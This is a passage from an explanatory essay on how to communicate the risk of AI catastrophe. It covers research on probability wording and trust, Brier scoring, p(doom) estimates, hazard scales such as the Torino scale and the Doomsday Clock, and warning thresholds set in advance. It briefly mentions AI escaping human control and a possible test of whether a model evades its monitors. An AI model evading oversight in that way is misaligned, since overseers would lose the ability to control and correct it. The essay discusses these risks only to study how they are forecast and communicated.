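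Wording that gets a warning more attention now may therefore make the speaker less believable later. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. They found that readers thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability". Juanchich also worries that "unlikely" makes people less willing to prepare. A 20% chance of an extreme rise in sea level is "not something communities can afford to ignore", she says in the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025). So "a small probability of extinction" may get more attention than "extinction is unlikely", but it makes readers focus on an event that will probably not happen.

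### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A speaker might also hesitate to give a range for fear of looking ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

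Trust in the figure averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The verbal statement reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% did not significantly reduce their trust in either the figure or the statisticians.

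The comparison slightly favours numbers, because "somewhat higher or lower" gives readers less information than a range, and a more precise verbal statement might have done better. The uncertainty was also about present facts that statisticians had measured. AI Impacts summarises the paper as showing that giving the public numerical uncertainty is "fine", which seems right for statistics. But people might react differently to a researcher who puts the chance of human extinction between 2% and 40%, since they could reasonably conclude that he doesn't know.

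In an earlier version of the road-salting game, described in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) gave 304 students 120 nights of temperature forecasts. Some got only the temperature, some also got advice, and others saw the chance of frost, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.14 with the temperature alone, 2.21 with advice, 2.58 with percentages and 2.82 with frequencies.

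The probabilities also improved decisions. When the forecasts were accurate, students with probabilities fell about $90 a night short of the best strategy, compared with $140 for students who saw only the temperature. When LeClerc doubled the size of the forecast errors, the shortfalls rose to between $320 and $355 with probabilities and to $521 without. Trust also fell, and probabilities did not significantly reduce the drop. Nor did they significantly help students who had seen the inaccurate forecasts first, which suggests that a forecaster can't easily make up for a bad start by switching to probabilities. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reports that adding advice to the probabilities brought no further improvement.

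Salting paid off whenever the chance of frost was at least 17%, but when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not. This is worrying for people who warn of improbable catastrophes, because a low probability can make people feel safe even when the stakes justify acting on it.

### How to score a forecaster

The strongest argument for probabilities is that people can check them against what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10% scores 0.1², or 0.01, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.9², or 0.81. If it happens, the two scores swap.

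Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because no figure gives them a better expected score than the one they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, which is 0.21. If she says 10% or 50% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.25.

Scoring gives forecasters no incentive to report their true probability of extinction, because forecasts can only be scored if extinction doesn't happen. A forecaster therefore gets the best score by saying 0%, whatever they believe. A researcher who honestly says 10% will always score slightly worse than one who dismissed the risk.

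A single forecast also can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because one event either happens or doesn't. Even LeClerc, with 60 different forecasts, had to group them into bands to check that frost came about as often as predicted, such as on about 11% of the nights with a stated chance of 10–16%. A researcher would need the results of roughly 150 to 200 independent forecasts to tell whether a forecaster's "10%" events happen 10% of the time or only 5%, and humanity will not get that many attempts at superintelligence.

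Near-term forecasts can partly substitute for the missing record. Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance to each of ten developments in AI over the next year, a sceptic gives each 20%, and eight of them happen. The researcher's average Brier score is 0.16 and the sceptic's is 0.52, where lower is better. The sceptic did worse than someone who gave every development a 50% chance, who would have scored 0.25.

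However, ten AI forecasts are not ten independent tests, because most of them may come true together if progress speeds up for one reason. The forecasts also leave open the main dispute, which is whether people can control superintelligence. Better questions would address that dispute more directly, such as whether a particular training method keeps working on more capable systems, or whether a model will evade its monitors in a specified test. Forecasters who expect catastrophe and forecasters who don't should state their probabilities before anyone runs the tests. If they agree on every question they can check, their scores will not help listeners choose between them.

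### What does a 10% p(doom) mean?

Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade was unusual mainly because so many people heard it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside heard a safety alarm when Jacob Coxon's post brought the habit of quoting such numbers to a mass audience. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

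The outsiders had reason to be alarmed if a researcher sincerely believed there was a 10% chance that everyone would die, even if he arrived at the figure by guesswork. But they could easily misjudge how firm the figure is. Boeing's 10% would presumably rest on tests of an actual aircraft. Someone could arrive at a p(doom) of 10% by thinking there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is very hard to control, in which case the chance of disaster is 50%, and an 80% chance that it is easy to control. A single good experiment could then move the figure to almost 50% or almost zero.

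Critics object that these probabilities have no base rate, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Defenders usually reply that people have to decide anyway. A government that lets companies keep developing AI is acting as if the risk is small enough to accept, whether or not anyone writes down a number. This is a good reason to state probabilities, but it doesn't make them accurate.

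Another complaint is that a figure like "10%" looks like a measurement and so seems more precise than it is. Speakers can give a range instead, which did not reduce their credibility in the experiments by Jenkins and colleagues. Hubinger's "over 10%" is imprecise, since it covers both 11% and 90%, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. He may have wanted to avoid overstating what he knew, but adding an upper limit would have told listeners much more.

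The vagueness of "doom" is a more practical problem because speakers could fix it. Axios calls the word a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe, from terrorists with biological weapons to AI that escapes human control. Hinton's figure is for extinction, but things could go "really, really badly" and still leave billions of people alive. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a further 10% chance that people survive but permanently lose control could honestly report a p(doom) of either 5% or 15%. Figures may also differ because one person means the next ten years and another means ever, or because only one of them assumes governments will step in.

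Hubinger did better than most here, because he specified extinction and gave a time limit. That makes some comparisons possible. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 4% over the four years left in Coxon's "end of the decade". Two speakers who both say AI "could kill us all" have no way to discover that they disagree by this much. (The risk is probably not the same every year, since it depends on when someone builds superintelligence.)

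Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Listeners may learn more from this statement than from the number, because outside experts can check it against the company's published plans, and he can withdraw it if the company finds a plan that works. Collins and Mandel similarly recommend that experts use numbers for forecasts and well-reasoned arguments for advice.

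### Scales that can go down

Some organisations use a scale with fixed levels instead of vague words or bare probabilities. How informative the scale remains depends heavily on whether the people in charge of it can lower the level as easily as they can raise it.

Astronomers rate asteroids that might hit the Earth on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The level depends on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release. Level 3, for example, means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area. According to the official description, new observations will most likely lower the asteroid to level 0.

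Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, in December 2024. It reached level 3 on the Torino impact hazard scale in January 2025, and on February 18 NASA put the chance of an impact in December 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, the estimate had fallen to almost zero and the asteroid was back at level 0.

The rise in the odds follows from the geometry, though it looks like an escalating false alarm. Suppose an asteroid might cross the Earth's orbit anywhere along a line 100 times as wide as the Earth, with every point equally likely. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations rule out two thirds of the line and the Earth is in the remaining third, the chance rises to 3%. The next observations will probably rule out the Earth too. Astronomers could explain this while the odds were still rising, so the later collapse matched what they had told people to expect. It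 gave people little reason to trust astronomers less, though that doesn't prove public trust held up.

The US government's color-coded terror alerts worked much less well. The system began in March 2002 and had five levels, from green (low risk of attack) to red (severe risk). In nine years the national level never fell below yellow, the middle color. Officials would have been blamed for lowering it just before an attack, but had little to fear from leaving it too high. People learn nothing from a level that stays the same whether or not an attack is likely. The colors also didn't tell people what the danger was or what to do about it.

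The government dropped the colors in 2011. Under the system that replaced them, an alert describes the threat and has an expiry date. The fear of blame remains, but an alert ends unless officials decide to extend it.

The Doomsday Clock is the closest of these scales to warnings about AI, because it concerns the destruction of civilisation and rests on judgment rather than measurement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists started it in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight. The Bulletin has moved it away from midnight eight times, including to 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War ended. But the last such move was in 2010, and in January 2026 the clock stood at 85 seconds to midnight.

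A minute on the clock doesn't correspond to any amount of time or any probability, so nobody can say whether 85 seconds was too alarming. The clock also has little room left to move closer to midnight. The Bulletin moved it by whole minutes for most of its history, but the latest changes were one second and then four. AI warnings have had the same problem since they reached "extinction" in 2023. Still, journalists report each new setting after nearly 80 years, so the clock seems to have kept its ability to attract attention much better than its ability to inform.

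AI has no equivalent of the Torino scale, and it would be hard to build one. Astronomers all track the same object using the same laws of motion, and when the estimated impact risk from 2024 YR4 peaked, the European Space Agency's figure was close to NASA's. AI researchers don't agree on what to measure. A scale run by a panel of experts would probably work more like the Doomsday Clock, and its members might feel the same pressure never to lower it that the terror-alert officials felt.

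### Saying in advance what would change the warning

A simpler approach is to state in advance which observable results would justify a warning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, bases a model's safeguards on what tests show it can do. In May 2025 the company tightened security and added protections against misuse for its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

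This was more informative than another statement that AI could be dangerous, because the company had described the threshold before it had the model. But in practice it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had not established that its model had, but "could not rule out" the possibility and chose to be cautious. Companies that write their own thresholds, run the tests and can revise the policy may also be tempted to change the thresholds, so a threshold is more credible if someone else does the testing.

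Individual researchers could do the same with their own estimates. Suppose one of them puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. She says she will raise this to 30% if, by the end of 2028, AI can run a leading company's research without people and nobody has shown a reliable way to control it. Otherwise she will lower it to 5%.

Her current estimate of 10% implies a 20% chance that the threshold will be crossed, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Listeners can't check her p(doom), but they can score the 20% forecast by the start of 2029. If she actually thinks the chance of crossing is 80%, her figures are inconsistent. Her current estimate should already be 25%, because it should account for the progress she expects.

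Such a warning could still fail. The researcher might have chosen the wrong threshold, or people might argue about whether AI had crossed it. She might also be reluctant to announce a lower estimate after years of urging people to worry. But her promise would be on record, and if she kept it, listeners would have a reason to take her seriously the next time she raised her estimate.
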